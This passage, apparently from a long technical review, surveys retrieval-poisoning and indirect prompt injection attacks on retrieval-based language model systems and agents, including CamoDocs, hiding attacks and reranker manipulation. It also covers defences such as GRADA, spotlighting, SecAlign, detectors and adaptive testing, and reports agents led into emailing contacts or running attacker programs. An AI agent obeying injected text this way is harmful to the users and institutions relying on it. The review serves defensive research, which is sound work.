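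The search steadily raises the probability of tokens that help. For example, if "warfarin" has a 1% probability at the third position but occurs there in 4% of the best triggers, its probability rises to 2.65%. The whole search takes 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's small model and at most $0.76 with the other commercial models.

On seven of the collections, triggers of five to ten tokens brought the planted text into the top five for nearly every question. On MS MARCO and ArguAna (a collection of arguments), triggers needed about 15 tokens to do this for more than 80% of questions. Copying the question, as PoisonedRAG does, worked for only about 20% of questions on ArguAna.

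The success of the attacks did not visibly depend on the number of documents in the collection, but it did depend on how closely the genuine documents matched the question. Chang and colleagues measured how similar the fifth-best genuine document was to each question. In the medical collection NFCorpus, the average similarity was 0.64, and every attack succeeded. In MS MARCO, the average was 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded, and similarity was as high as 0.82 where it failed. A hospital archive with a dozen good pages on ibuprofen and warfarin should therefore be harder to poison on that topic than one with a single page.

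The attacker also has to know or guess which embedding model the system uses. Triggers made with other models got the text into the top five results from OpenAI's model for at most 30% of questions, compared with 90% for triggers made with OpenAI's model itself. Triggers made with OpenAI's model transferred better, working for an average of 74% of questions across all eight models tested.

Planted text did not always change a model's answer, even when the search retrieved it. Chang and colleagues gave the retrieved passages to about a dozen open language models and counted how often the planted text produced a "Yes" that the clean collection had not. Depending on the model, the success rate was 70% to 100% on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, but only 10% to 80% on FEVER, a collection for checking facts. Retrieval was nearly perfect on both, so the difference must arise mainly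 after the search.

### Tests that skip the search

Many experiments measure only the second factor. Chang and colleagues list the usual shortcuts: the user asks for the latest email, which is the poisoned one; the collection contains only the malicious text; or the user's question must contain words the attacker chose. The RobustRAG tests also placed a malicious passage among the ten the model received, and Hofer and colleagues planted instructions in data their agents read.

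Whether this is a mistake depends on the system. When a clinician opens a discharge note and asks about it, the model certainly reads the note, so the first factor is 1 and the result needs no correction. For a forged page in an archive, the same result gives only the second factor. The risk is that result multiplied by the chance that the search retrieves the page.

However, the correction is not always downwards. Chang and colleagues planted emails in the real archive of the energy firm Enron and had agents answer ten common questions about the archive. They compared giving the agent the instruction directly with letting it search for the instruction, using either a trigger alone or a trigger followed by the question.

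| Model and attacker's goal | Instruction handed over | Trigger | Trigger and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: give a fixed answer | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini: send on a copy of the attack | 83% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini: email every contact | 47% | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini: run a harmful program | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4o in a team of agents: run a harmful program | 58% | 72% | 80% |

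In the last two columns, the search returned the planted email in at least 98% of cases, so the differences come almost entirely from the second factor. Chang and colleagues suggest that a text more similar to the question is also more likely to influence the agent. Because the experiment used only ten questions and five repetitions, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The first row matters most for document questions. Even when retrieval was nearly perfect, GPT-4o rarely gave the fixed answer, but a team of agents built on the same model ran the attacker's program in most trials. As in the results from Hofer and colleagues, the success rate for actions is a poor guide to the success rate for answers.

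### Hiding a document from unknown questions

All of these attackers know the question in advance. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows neither the question nor the retriever and can only add a few tokens to an existing page, as a Wikipedia contributor might. This attacker wants the page to disappear from the results, like the ibuprofen warning in the earlier example of a malicious prefix.

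The attacker has a language model write several questions that the page might answer, and then looks for additions that minimise

max over the questions of similarity(page + additions, question)

The maximum matters because the page has to move away from every likely question. The search alternates between changing the added tokens to move the page away from the closest question and changing the questions to move them back towards the page. The second step is meant to stop the tokens from avoiding only a few particular wordings. The attacker runs the search on a small open model they control, and it takes about 23 seconds per page.

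Li and colleagues added ten tokens to each page that answered a question, in four subject collections, and measured the share of these pages that each of seven retrievers ranked in its top 50. The share fell from 44.2% to 37.5% with a retriever based on Qwen1.5, the same family as the attacker's model. It fell by 1 to 4 percentage points with five others and hardly changed with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (33.3% to 32.9%). The effects were modest, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the model's answers got worse.

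An attacker who knows neither the question nor the retriever can sometimes use this method to bury a page, but can hardly promote one. Reversing the method to push a page towards unrelated questions raised its appearances in the top 50 from 0.23% to 0.60%.

One advantage of the hiding attack over planting a forgery is that most defences examine the documents that the search returns, so they cannot detect a missing one. A hospital could catch such an attack by regularly running important test questions and checking that the expected warnings still appear.

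### Words that imitate a ranking model's prompt

Many systems search in two stages. A fast search picks perhaps 100 or 1,000 candidate documents, then a slower model called a *reranker* puts them in order, usually by reading the query and each candidate together. An attacker can try to manipulate the reranker too, through the text of a document.

monoT5, an older reranker, receives the query and the document in a fixed template that ends with "Relevant:". It scores the document by the probability that the next word is "true". Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, tested whether adding words from this template to a document raises its score. The attacker needs to know the template, but not the question or the model's parameters.

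In one experiment, monoT5 reranked 1,000 passages per question. Putting the prompt template's word for relevance at the start of a passage five times made the base-size version of the model rank that passage higher in 78% of cases on one set of questions and 75% on another. The average rise was 64 places on the first set and 51 on the second. The word had little effect on the largest version of monoT5 and none on BM25, a standard keyword search that scores documents by the words they share with the query.

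The results don't fit well with the explanation that the model finds a verdict in the document and repeats it. On the base model, adding the template's word followed by "false" raised passages more than adding it followed by "true". Phrases with the neutral word "information", which Parry and colleagues had included as a control, raised passages by up to 111 places on the smallest model. The model seems to have reacted to odd additions in general as well as to its own template.

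An average rise of 64 places is also less dangerous than it sounds, because a passage that moves from 300th to 236th place still doesn't reach a model that reads only the top five. Passages that started near the top moved less.

Newer rerankers are vulnerable to a simpler trick, copying the question into the document. Rerankers select documents that match the question, and a copy of the question matches it very well. Zheng and colleagues found that two newer rerankers, HLATR and BGE-reranker, left the success rates of poisoning attacks largely unchanged. When Jung and colleagues used a later BGE model to choose five documents from the top 100, PoisonedRAG still succeeded in 61% to 69% of cases across five language models.

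A reranker also cannot restore a document that the first stage dropped. Li and colleagues combined a retriever based on Google's Gemma with Qwen3-reranker-0.6B, and their hiding attack still lowered the quality of the top 25 results in three of four subjects. None of these tests imitates a newer reranker's prompt, so they do not show whether newer rerankers still have monoT5's weakness.

### Comparing the documents with one another

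A forged document that copies the question often resembles the question more than it resembles the genuine documents on the subject. Zheng and colleagues use this in GRADA, a defence that reranks documents by how well they agree with one another. The system retrieves ten documents instead of five and links each pair with a weight:

wᵢⱼ = max(0, sim(i, j) − α × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)])

Here sim(i, j) is the similarity of the two documents, q is the query and α sets the size of a penalty for resembling the query too closely. Each document then repeatedly passes its score to the others in proportion to these weights, as in Google's original PageRank method for web pages:

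score of i = 0.15/n + 0.85 × Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ / total weight of j's links) × score of j

where n is the number of documents. The system keeps the five with the highest scores.

In an invented example with α = 0.3, two genuine warnings have a similarity of 0.7 to each other and 0.6 to the question. A forgery has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.5 to each warning. The link between the warnings has a weight of 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.34, while each link to the forgery has a weight of 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.05. After scores pass repeatedly along these links, each warning has a score of 0.43 and the forgery 0.14, although the forgery matched the question best.

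Zheng and colleagues tested GRADA against PoisonedRAG with one planted text and GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| GRADA, comparing vectors | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| GRADA, comparing words | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| GRADA, comparing words, with the penalty | 3% | 8.5% |

Zheng and colleagues report little loss of accuracy, and GRADA kept more right answers than RobustRAG's keyword method. On HotpotQA, the versions without the penalty reduced the attack success rate by only about 10 percentage points. They think this is because questions that combine several facts need documents that differ from one another.

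GRADA depends on retrieving a wider set of documents, because genuine documents have to outnumber forged ones. Zheng and colleagues point out that if all five original results are forged, retrieving five more genuine ones makes the numbers equal. An attacker who plants ten texts could fill the wider list too. GRADA could also penalise a correct document that disagrees with the rest, such as a new guideline that overturns several old ones.

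### CamoDocs

CamoDocs, which Jung and colleagues published in August 2026, is an attack designed to survive filters. It does not copy the question, and it spreads the planted texts apart so that they do not form a suspicious cluster. The attacker builds ten texts for each question:

1. A language model writes five harmless drafts on the subject and five that support the false answer.
2. Software cuts each draft in two, which gives ten harmless and ten false pieces.
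3. It replaces 30 tokens in each harmless piece, one at a time, to push the pieces' vectors away from their common centre. Among the promising replacements, it considers only those that a small language model, GPT-2, finds least improbable.
4. It joins each harmless piece to a false one.

The spread has a limit, which follows from a simple identity:

mean squared distance to the question = mean squared distance to the centre + squared distance from the centre to the question

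The poisoned texts cannot all be close to the question and far from one another. If the search returns only texts whose squared distance to the question is at most 0.5, the mean squared distance of those texts from their own centre cannot exceed 0.5. To spread the texts further and make them harder to detect, the attacker has to accept that the search will return fewer of them.

Jung and colleagues tested the attack on five language models with seven defences. These are the success rates on HotpotQA for the two commercial models:

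| Defence | PoisonedRAG, GPT-5.4-mini | CamoDocs, GPT-5.4-mini | CamoDocs, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that nearly copy the question | 9.2% | 75.5% | 72.2% |
| Vote among answers from separate documents | 60.4% | 69.4% | 63.7% |
| RobustRAG's keyword method | 52.4% | 61.3% | 56.2% |
| Remove the two documents with the most unusual vectors | 62.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% |
| Let another language model reject suspicious documents | 62.8% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
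| Let a reranker choose five from the top 100 | 61.3% | 56.8% | 45.3% |
| TrustRAG: remove tight clusters and conflicting documents | 5.6% | 23.9% | 8.3% |

On this collection, CamoDocs defeated every defence except TrustRAG, although reranking weakened the attack. The voting methods failed because poisoned texts outnumbered clean ones. In a related test, 94% of the documents the search returned were the attacker's.

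CamoDocs did much worse on the other two collections. Averaged over the seven defences, it succeeded in 32% to 35% of cases on Natural Questions and about 25% on MS MARCO, depending on the open model. PoisonedRAG averaged 42% to 46% on both. CamoDocs is harder to filter, but PoisonedRAG's undisguised copy of the question works better where no defence checks for it.

Planting more texts did not help the attacker against TrustRAG. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 29.1% of the time with ten planted texts per question and 19.0% with 25, probably because the larger group formed a denser cluster.

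### What the defences cost and miss

Checking for copied questions lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and by 2.5 to 3.3 points on MS MARCO. It reduced the success rates of all three older attacks that Jung and colleagues tested to below 12%, so it is worth using even though CamoDocs evades it.

The model-based filter, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was better at catching instructions than false statements. On HotpotQA, with the three open models, attacks containing an explicit instruction succeeded 28% to 32% of the time despite the filter, compared with about 71% for CamoDocs. A forged guideline, like the false sentence about warfarin, contains no instruction for the filter to catch.

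Rewording the question before the search did little to stop the attacks in either study that tried it. CamoDocs still succeeded 76.2% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. Chang and colleagues found that rewording lowered the retrieval of their planted texts by less than 10% on most collections, and did not lower it at all when the attacker had prepared for several wordings. Because a good search engine returns similar documents for similar questions, an attacker has to predict the subject of a clinician's question but not its exact words.

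A filter for improbable text did no better against CamoDocs, which succeeded 75.9% of the time. Jung and colleagues had set the filter to keep every genuine document, so it also let through the planted texts, which were no more improbable than the most improbable genuine ones.

TrustRAG can make answers much less accurate by removing useful documents. Jung and colleagues tested it on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news stories, so no model can have learned the answers in training. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. Without documents, the model scored 3.3%. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%, because the model had already learned many of the answers. A hospital's local rules and its patients' histories are more like NeoQA, since a model will not have seen them in training.

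Jung and colleagues did not test GRADA. GRADA's published results cover a single planted text, but ten planted texts could fill all ten places in its wider search, leaving no genuine documents for it to select.

### Control over who may add documents

Every attack in this section requires permission to add or edit documents. Removing that permission from outsiders brings the first factor close to zero for planted texts, whatever the attacker knows about the retriever. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that strict controls or manual review would make their attack harder, but none of these studies measured how much harder.

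A hospital can control its guidelines in this way but not its incoming letters and emails. It could keep the guidelines in a separate collection and look up drug rules only there. Reviewers would have to check edits as well as new documents, because the attack that hides a page only adds a few words to it. For collections that must stay open, the system could limit how many of the top five passages come from one contributor. This should weaken CamoDocs, which needs many planted texts to dominate the results, unless the attacker can open more accounts. The limit wouldn't help against the attack by Chang and colleagues, which needs only one text.

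## Defences tested against fixed attacks

A hospital that accepts outside letters can't control their contents, so it also needs defences that work on whatever text arrives. Its developers can change the prompt around the document, train the model to ignore injected instructions, check the input before the model reads it, or check the answer before the clinician sees it. Researchers have tested most of these defences against fixed attacks, which are not adapted to the defence being tested.

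### BIPIA and AgentDojo

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) presents a test set called BIPIA. The model must either answer a question about an email, a news page, a table or some faulty code, or summarise a news article. Each text contains an injected instruction at the beginning, middle or end. The test portion has 86,250 prompts, built from 400 texts and 125 instructions.

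Four of BIPIA's five tasks are questions about a document, so they are fairly similar to the ibuprofen case. Its attacks are less similar. Some are meant to change the subject, some to alter the answer, and some to achieve another goal, such as promoting fake antivirus software. Yi and colleagues excluded attacks that could harm anyone's health or property, so a BIPIA score doesn't show how often a model would approve a dangerous drug.

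All 25 models tested were vulnerable to the attacks, which succeeded 11.8% of the time on average and 31.0% of the time on GPT-4. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they are better at following instructions of any kind. The attacks worked best when their instructions came at the end of the text.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents by combining 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Hofer and colleagues describe it as having over 900 combinations. Some user tasks are questions about stored information, such as how many appointments the user has on a certain day, but the attacker typically wants an action, such as a bank transfer or an email containing a security code.

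The two test sets also score attacks differently. AgentDojo runs a program that checks the outcome, for instance whether money has been moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. BIPIA uses both rules and a model judge, and later studies have changed the judge. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) instructs its judge to count any influence from the injected text as a success, and to lean towards success when uncertain. Its BIPIA results are therefore not comparable with those of Yi and colleagues.

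### Changing the prompt

The simplest defence is a sentence warning the model not to obey instructions in the document. Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested such a warning on 1,000 synthetic documents in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Each document contained a variation of one attack, an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. The warning barely changed the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo, which stayed at around 60%. Adding *delimiters*, symbols that mark where the document begins and ends, roughly halved that rate. But an attacker who learns the symbols can add a false ending to the document and write instructions after it.

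*Spotlighting* refers to techniques that help a model tell untrusted text from its instructions. The weakest version puts delimiters around the document. A stronger one, *datamarking*, replaces every space in the document with an unusual character and tells the model to take no instructions from marked text. An attacker can no longer get around the defence by faking the end of the document, because the software marks the fake ending too.

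Datamarking cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries from about 50% to 3.1%. When the models answered questions about the documents with datamarking, the rates were 8.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.0% for GPT-4. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests, including the SQuAD questions that Jia and Liang had used.

The third version encodes the whole document, for instance in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, this lowered the attack success rate to 0.0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions, but the model made mistakes when decoding the text. GPT-4 decoded it much better. In a hospital, a decoding mistake could change a dose, so even a capable model would need testing on real notes first.

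Hines and colleagues explain spotlighting as a continuous signal of where text came from. Google's tests of its own version, which inserts a marker every eight characters in an email, suggest a different mechanism. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers work mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, so the model is less likely to recognise it as an instruction. If so, the model hasn't learned to distrust the email's author. Despite the markers, it might understand a plain false statement as well as it understands the rest of the email, which it still has to summarise.

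Yi and colleagues tried moving the document to an earlier turn of the conversation, so that the user's request stands alone in the latest turn. They also tried showing the model examples of injected instructions being ignored. Both methods included a warning. These are the success rates for GPT-4 on BIPIA:

| Task | No defence | Document in an earlier turn | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
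| Questions about emails | 15.2% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| Questions about news pages | 27.9% | 25.9% | 23.8% |
| Questions about tables | 34.7% | 29.7% | 32.4% |
| News summaries | 39.2% | 18.1% | 30.8% |
| Questions about code | 28.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| All tasks | 31.0% | 20.6% | 24.1% |

The overall figures do not show how little the methods helped with news pages and tables. Moving the document helped much more with summaries. Yi and colleagues note that the question tasks already put the user's question after the document, whereas the summary prompts had no instruction at the end. The question tasks therefore had part of the benefit before anyone added a defence.

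Repeating the task after the document uses the same effect. In AgentDojo, when the software repeated the user's request after every tool call, the strongest attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 27.8% of cases. Without a defence, the success rate was 47.7% in one of the paper's comparisons and 57.7% in another. When nobody attacked it, the agent also completed more tasks with the repetition (85.5%) than without it (69.0%), presumably because the repetition kept it focused on the request. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that this defence would stop an attacker who knew about it, since an injection could tell the model to ignore any later instructions.

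Debenedetti and colleagues had more success with a filter that makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted text. An agent that has chosen only the tool for reading emails can't send one. The filter lowered the attack's success rate to 7.5%. It is a simpler version of the designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions, and like them it doesn't protect the content of an answer. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of an injection in a hotel listing that makes the agent always recommend that hotel.

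### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in documents, rather than rely on it to follow a warning in the prompt. OpenAI's *instruction hierarchy* ranks sources of text, with the developer's instructions above retrieved documents, and trains the model to follow the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini.

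StruQ, a method from 2024, gives the trusted instruction and the document separate places in the prompt, marked by special tokens. A filter removes these tokens from the document, so an attacker can't type them. The developers then train the model on documents with injections. Suppose that x is a prompt containing the clinician's question and a discharge note into which someone has inserted a request for a poem. The right response, y_w, answers the clinician's question. StruQ's training lowers

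−log p(y_w | x)

which makes the right response more probable. The formula does not mention the poem, y_l.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this omission leaves models open to new attacks. A classifier with few possible outputs can hardly raise the probability of the right one without lowering the others, but a language model has endless possible outputs. SecAlign therefore trains on triples (x, y_w, y_l) and teaches the model to prefer y_w to y_l. It uses a standard technique called *direct preference optimisation*, which lowers this loss:

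−log σ(β × [log(p(y_w | x) / p₀(y_w | x)) − log(p(y_l | x) / p₀(y_l | x))])

Here p is the model in training and p₀ is a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training responds to the difference.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the answer about ibuprofen and cuts the poem's probability to a tenth of its initial value. With β = 1, the loss falls to log(21/20), about 0.05. If the poem's probability had not changed, the loss would be about 0.41. StruQ's loss would be the same whether or not the poem became less likely.

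SecAlign needs no hand-labelled examples, because the right response is always the one that answers the trusted instruction. Chen and colleagues trained on two simple kinds of injection, then tested five models on three handwritten attacks and three found by optimisation, including a version of GCG. The handwritten attacks never succeeded. The optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, and at most 8% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An optimised attack on StruQ had succeeded more than half the time. The models were about as useful on ordinary tasks as they were before SecAlign training.

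These optimised attacks relied on full access to the models, which makes the test harder than one with a list of handwritten sentences. But they were general attacks adapted to injection, and attackers have since designed methods specifically for models trained this way.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the successor to SecAlign, changes the training data in two ways. It puts the injection at a random position, and it has the model itself write both responses before training. The model's answer to the clean prompt becomes the preferred response, y_w, and its answer to the injected instruction becomes the rejected response, y_l. This keeps the trained model close to its old behaviour except in obeying injections. It probably also preserves the old model's mistakes, since the model's clean answer counts as right even if it misread the document.

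The choice of training answers can seriously harm a model's other abilities. Yi and colleagues trained two Vicuna models on BIPIA-style prompts, with reference answers from the dataset, the untrained model or GPT-4. With GPT-4's answers, the attack success rate fell from 12.4% to 0.5% on the smaller model and from 15.3% to 0.5% on the larger. With the dataset's answers, the rate on the larger model fell to 1.9%, and its score on clean BIPIA tasks barely changed, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 5.2 to 1.7 out of 10.

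None of these methods protects against the false sentence about warfarin, because the right response in the training data would rely on it too.

### Checking the query and the answer

Developers designed many other defences for jailbreaks, in which the query is the suspect text. A *perplexity filter* uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is. For a text of n tokens, the perplexity is

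exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. A GCG suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 0.001 has a perplexity of 1,000, so the filter can easily spot it on its own. It is harder to spot in a long document, because adding 20 such tokens to 480 ordinary ones raises the perplexity of the whole document only from 10 to 12. The filter therefore has to score short stretches separately, but in a short stretch an unusual drug name or a list of abbreviations may also look improbable. An injection or false statement in plain English won't look improbable.

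*Paraphrasing* has a model reword the query before answering it, which usually breaks a string of optimised tokens but keeps the request. SmoothLLM changes characters at random, which also relies on these strings breaking easily. Both methods are risky for documents, because rewording a discharge note may lose a detail and one random change can turn "5 mg" into "8 mg".

Output checks examine the finished answer. The simplest look for forbidden phrases, while others use a trained classifier or ask the model to judge its own response. *Back-translation* reconstructs the question that would have produced the answer and tests whether the model would refuse it. The reconstruction is based on the answer alone, so it leaves out the wording the attacker used to disguise the request.

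All these output checks look for content that is harmful in itself, so none would flag a wrong "yes" about ibuprofen.

### Nine defences under one protocol

Most developers test their own defence on their own selection of models and attacks. Hong and colleagues tested nine defences under one protocol, with 11 models, 20 jailbreak attacks and 100 harmful requests. They also measured what each defence did to harmless tasks. Five defences worked with hosted models, while the other four needed access to the inside of the model and so ran only on five open ones. The changes below are in percentage points:

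| Defence | Attack success before | After | Change in multiple-choice accuracy | Change in following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Six hosted models* | | | | |
| Phrase filter on answers | 26.5% | 2.7% | −60.6 | −54.1 |
| Back-translation | 26.5% | 4.6% | −78.5 | −60.0 |
| Word filter on queries | 26.6% | 9.9% | −69.0 | −62.6 |
| JailGuard | 26.6% | 16.5% | −18.2 | −12.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 26.5% | 22.8% | −2.8 | −9.7 |
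| *Five open models* | | | | |
| PrimeGuard | 37.9% | 6.9% | −4.0 | −9.9 |
| Perplexity filter on answers | 37.7% | 34.9% | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| GradSafe | 38.3% | 36.8% | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| RPO | 37.9% | 41.2% | −1.8 | −7.2 |

The three defences that stopped most attacks on the hosted models made those models nearly useless. The phrase filter cut multiple-choice accuracy from 89.2% to about 29%, and refusals explain much of that loss. Back-translation lowered accuracy even more but added few refusals, so a developer who counted only refusals would have missed the damage.

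SmoothLLM was much gentler, but it stopped few attacks and was the slowest, at 104 seconds per run. In 6.7% of cases it also turned a safe response to an attack into a harmful one. PrimeGuard, which routes each query according to its assessed risk, had the best balance on the open models.

The software measures the perplexity of the model's answers, whereas the original method measures the perplexity of queries. The poor result is therefore weak evidence of how well a perplexity filter on the input would work.

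RPO adds an optimised safety text to the prompt, and whether it appears to help depends on how attack success is judged. With RPO, attack success rose by 3.2 points according to the main judge and showed no clear change according to a second judge. It fell by 2.0 points under a check that only looks for refusal phrases, so developers who chose that check would have reported that their defence worked.

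These tests contain no injected documents, and their harmless tasks are general-knowledge questions and writing exercises. They therefore can't show how well the defences would protect a model answering the ibuprofen question.

### SRD-GUARD

A defence published in September 2026 tries to avoid needless refusals by comparing several versions of the same request. Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-GUARD*, start from the idea that a jailbreak often wraps a harmful request in a story or a claim about research. The wrapping makes the request look safer than it is, so removing it should raise the apparent risk. The system works as follows:

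1. A language model rewrites the query five times, stating more directly what the user wants.
2. Four other models score the original and each rewrite for risk, from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each version.
3. If any version scores 6 or more, the system blocks the query. If all score below 3, it passes the original on unchanged.
4. In the remaining cases, it subtracts the original's score from the average score of the rewrites. If the difference is positive, it sends the riskiest rewrite to the model with a warning. Otherwise it sends the original with a warning.

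Wang and colleagues tested the system on 300 harmful requests, each disguised by three jailbreak methods, and on 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous. With a version of Llama-3-8B that had its safety training removed, the system prevented harmful output for 85% to 98% of the attacks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it prevented harmful output for all of them. It refused 8% of the harmless requests with Llama and 12% with DeepSeek, about two percentage points more than the models refused without it. A competing defence refused 46% with Llama and 38% with DeepSeek.

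Without rewriting, the average share of attacks stopped on Llama fell from 91% to 51%. Adding a fifth scoring model lowered the share stopped for one of the three attacks from 85% to 66% and raised refusals from 8% to 32%. A system this sensitive to its settings may do worse on attacks and questions unlike those in the test.

The fourth step could cause problems in a hospital. A clinician's question about the largest safe dose for a child might fall in the middle range, and the riskiest rewrite might ask which dose would harm the child. The model would then answer that question instead. The system would also miss the attack in the note when a clinician asks an honest question about ibuprofen, because it examines only the user's prompt.

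### Detectors and false alarms

Injection detectors do examine the document, but the three described here look for instructions, not false statements. Meta's PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier trained to recognise attacks. DataSentinel gives a language model the document along with an order to repeat a secret code. If the model doesn't repeat the code, something in the document has probably diverted it. PromptArmor asks a general-purpose language model to find the injected text and remove it before the main model reads the document.

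Debenedetti and colleagues put an older classifier, made by ProtectAI, between the tools and the agent in AgentDojo. The classifier stopped the agent whenever it flagged something. The attack's success rate fell to 8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed correctly under attack also fell, from 50% to 21%. Some of these stops were justified, but they also report that the classifier raised too many false alarms.

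False alarms matter more in real use than in tests because real attacks are much rarer. Suppose that a hospital's detector reads 100,000 documents, of which ten contain an attack. It catches all ten, and it wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents:

- Clean documents: 100,000 − 10 = 99,990
- False alarms: 1% of 99,990, or about 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 10 / (10 + 1,000), or about 1%

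If staff spent three minutes checking each flagged document, they would need about 50 hours to find ten attacks. After several hundred false alarms, they might well start approving documents without reading them. If the hospital blocked flagged documents automatically, about 1,000 genuine letters and notes would never reach the model.

If half the documents in a test set contained attacks, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. In the hospital, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one clean document in 10,000, for half the alarms to be real. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of clean documents, preferably from the hospital. Discharge notes contain many legitimate instructions, such as telling the patient to stop taking a drug, so a detector trained on emails and web pages may flag clean notes more often.

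A second detector that reads only the flagged documents could leave fewer false alarms to check. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents, about ten false alarms would remain, provided the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. That is unlikely if both react to the same unusual sentences.

### What a fixed set of attacks can establish

One successful attack from a fixed set proves that a defence is incomplete. A fixed set also allows a fair comparison of defences, because each is tested on the same texts, and it gives a reasonable estimate of the risk from attackers who copy known examples.

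A defence that stops every attack in a test may still fail against other attacks. If it stops all n attacks, its failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, provided that future attacks are drawn at random from the same source. Hines and colleagues tested datamarking on 1,000 documents with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and no attack succeeded, which gives an upper limit of 0.3%. But those documents all contain variations of one attack, which asks for a keyword, so the limit applies only to that attack. Someone who wants a particular answer about ibuprofen has no reason to use that attack or to choose one at random.

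The wording of a fixed attack can matter more than the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings with the same goals on GPT-4o with no added defence. Three succeeded in 3.7% to 5.7% of cases. The fourth, which was framed as an important message from the user, succeeded in 57.7%. Researchers who had tested only the first three would have concluded that GPT-4o hardly needed protection. In another comparison, addressing the message to the wrong model cut its success rate from 45.8% to 23.7%, so a test set written for one model may make another look safer than it is.

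The scoring also limits what these tests can show. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) points out that these test sets mostly record only whether an attack succeeded. Under this scoring, an irrelevant joke in a summary counts as much as a wrong dose.

A hospital could build a more relevant fixed test set from its own documents. It would remove patients' names from discharge notes, add instructions to some notes and false statements to others, and ask the drug questions that clinicians ask. Notes with nothing added would show how often the defence blocks or spoils a correct answer. Rerunning the tests after every change to the model, prompt or search would show whether an old attack had started to work again.

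## Defences tested against attackers who adapt

An *adaptive attack* is one designed or revised to defeat a particular defence. For example, an attacker who learns that a hospital uses datamarking can set up a similar system, add the same markers and try different wordings until one works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, recommends that testers start only after the developers have fully specified the defence. If the developers later change it, the testers have to adapt their attack again.

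The same paper recommends that testers use many attacks and report the result of the best one for each input. Suppose one attack changes the answers for 40 of 100 discharge notes, and another does so for 40 different notes. Reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 80% of the notes.

Developers often test their own defences with attacks that are too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed all thirteen of the published image-classifier defences they examined, even though the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single method would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated because each attack needs careful tuning. Language models can now do some of that tuning.

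### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero:

- Changes to the prompt: spotlighting, repeating the user's request, and RPO.
- Training: StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks.
- Detectors: ProtectAI's classifier, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
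- Hidden checks: DataSentinel, and MELON, which runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs.

All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the system's response, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. They used four versions of this loop:

- *Gradient search* was GCG, which they used only against RPO.
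- In *reinforcement learning*, a language model revises its attack over five rounds, and training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attacks more likely.
- In *model-guided search*, a language model reads a selection of earlier attempts, with scores and comments, and writes new variants. It had up to 800 queries per case.
- *Human attackers* took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

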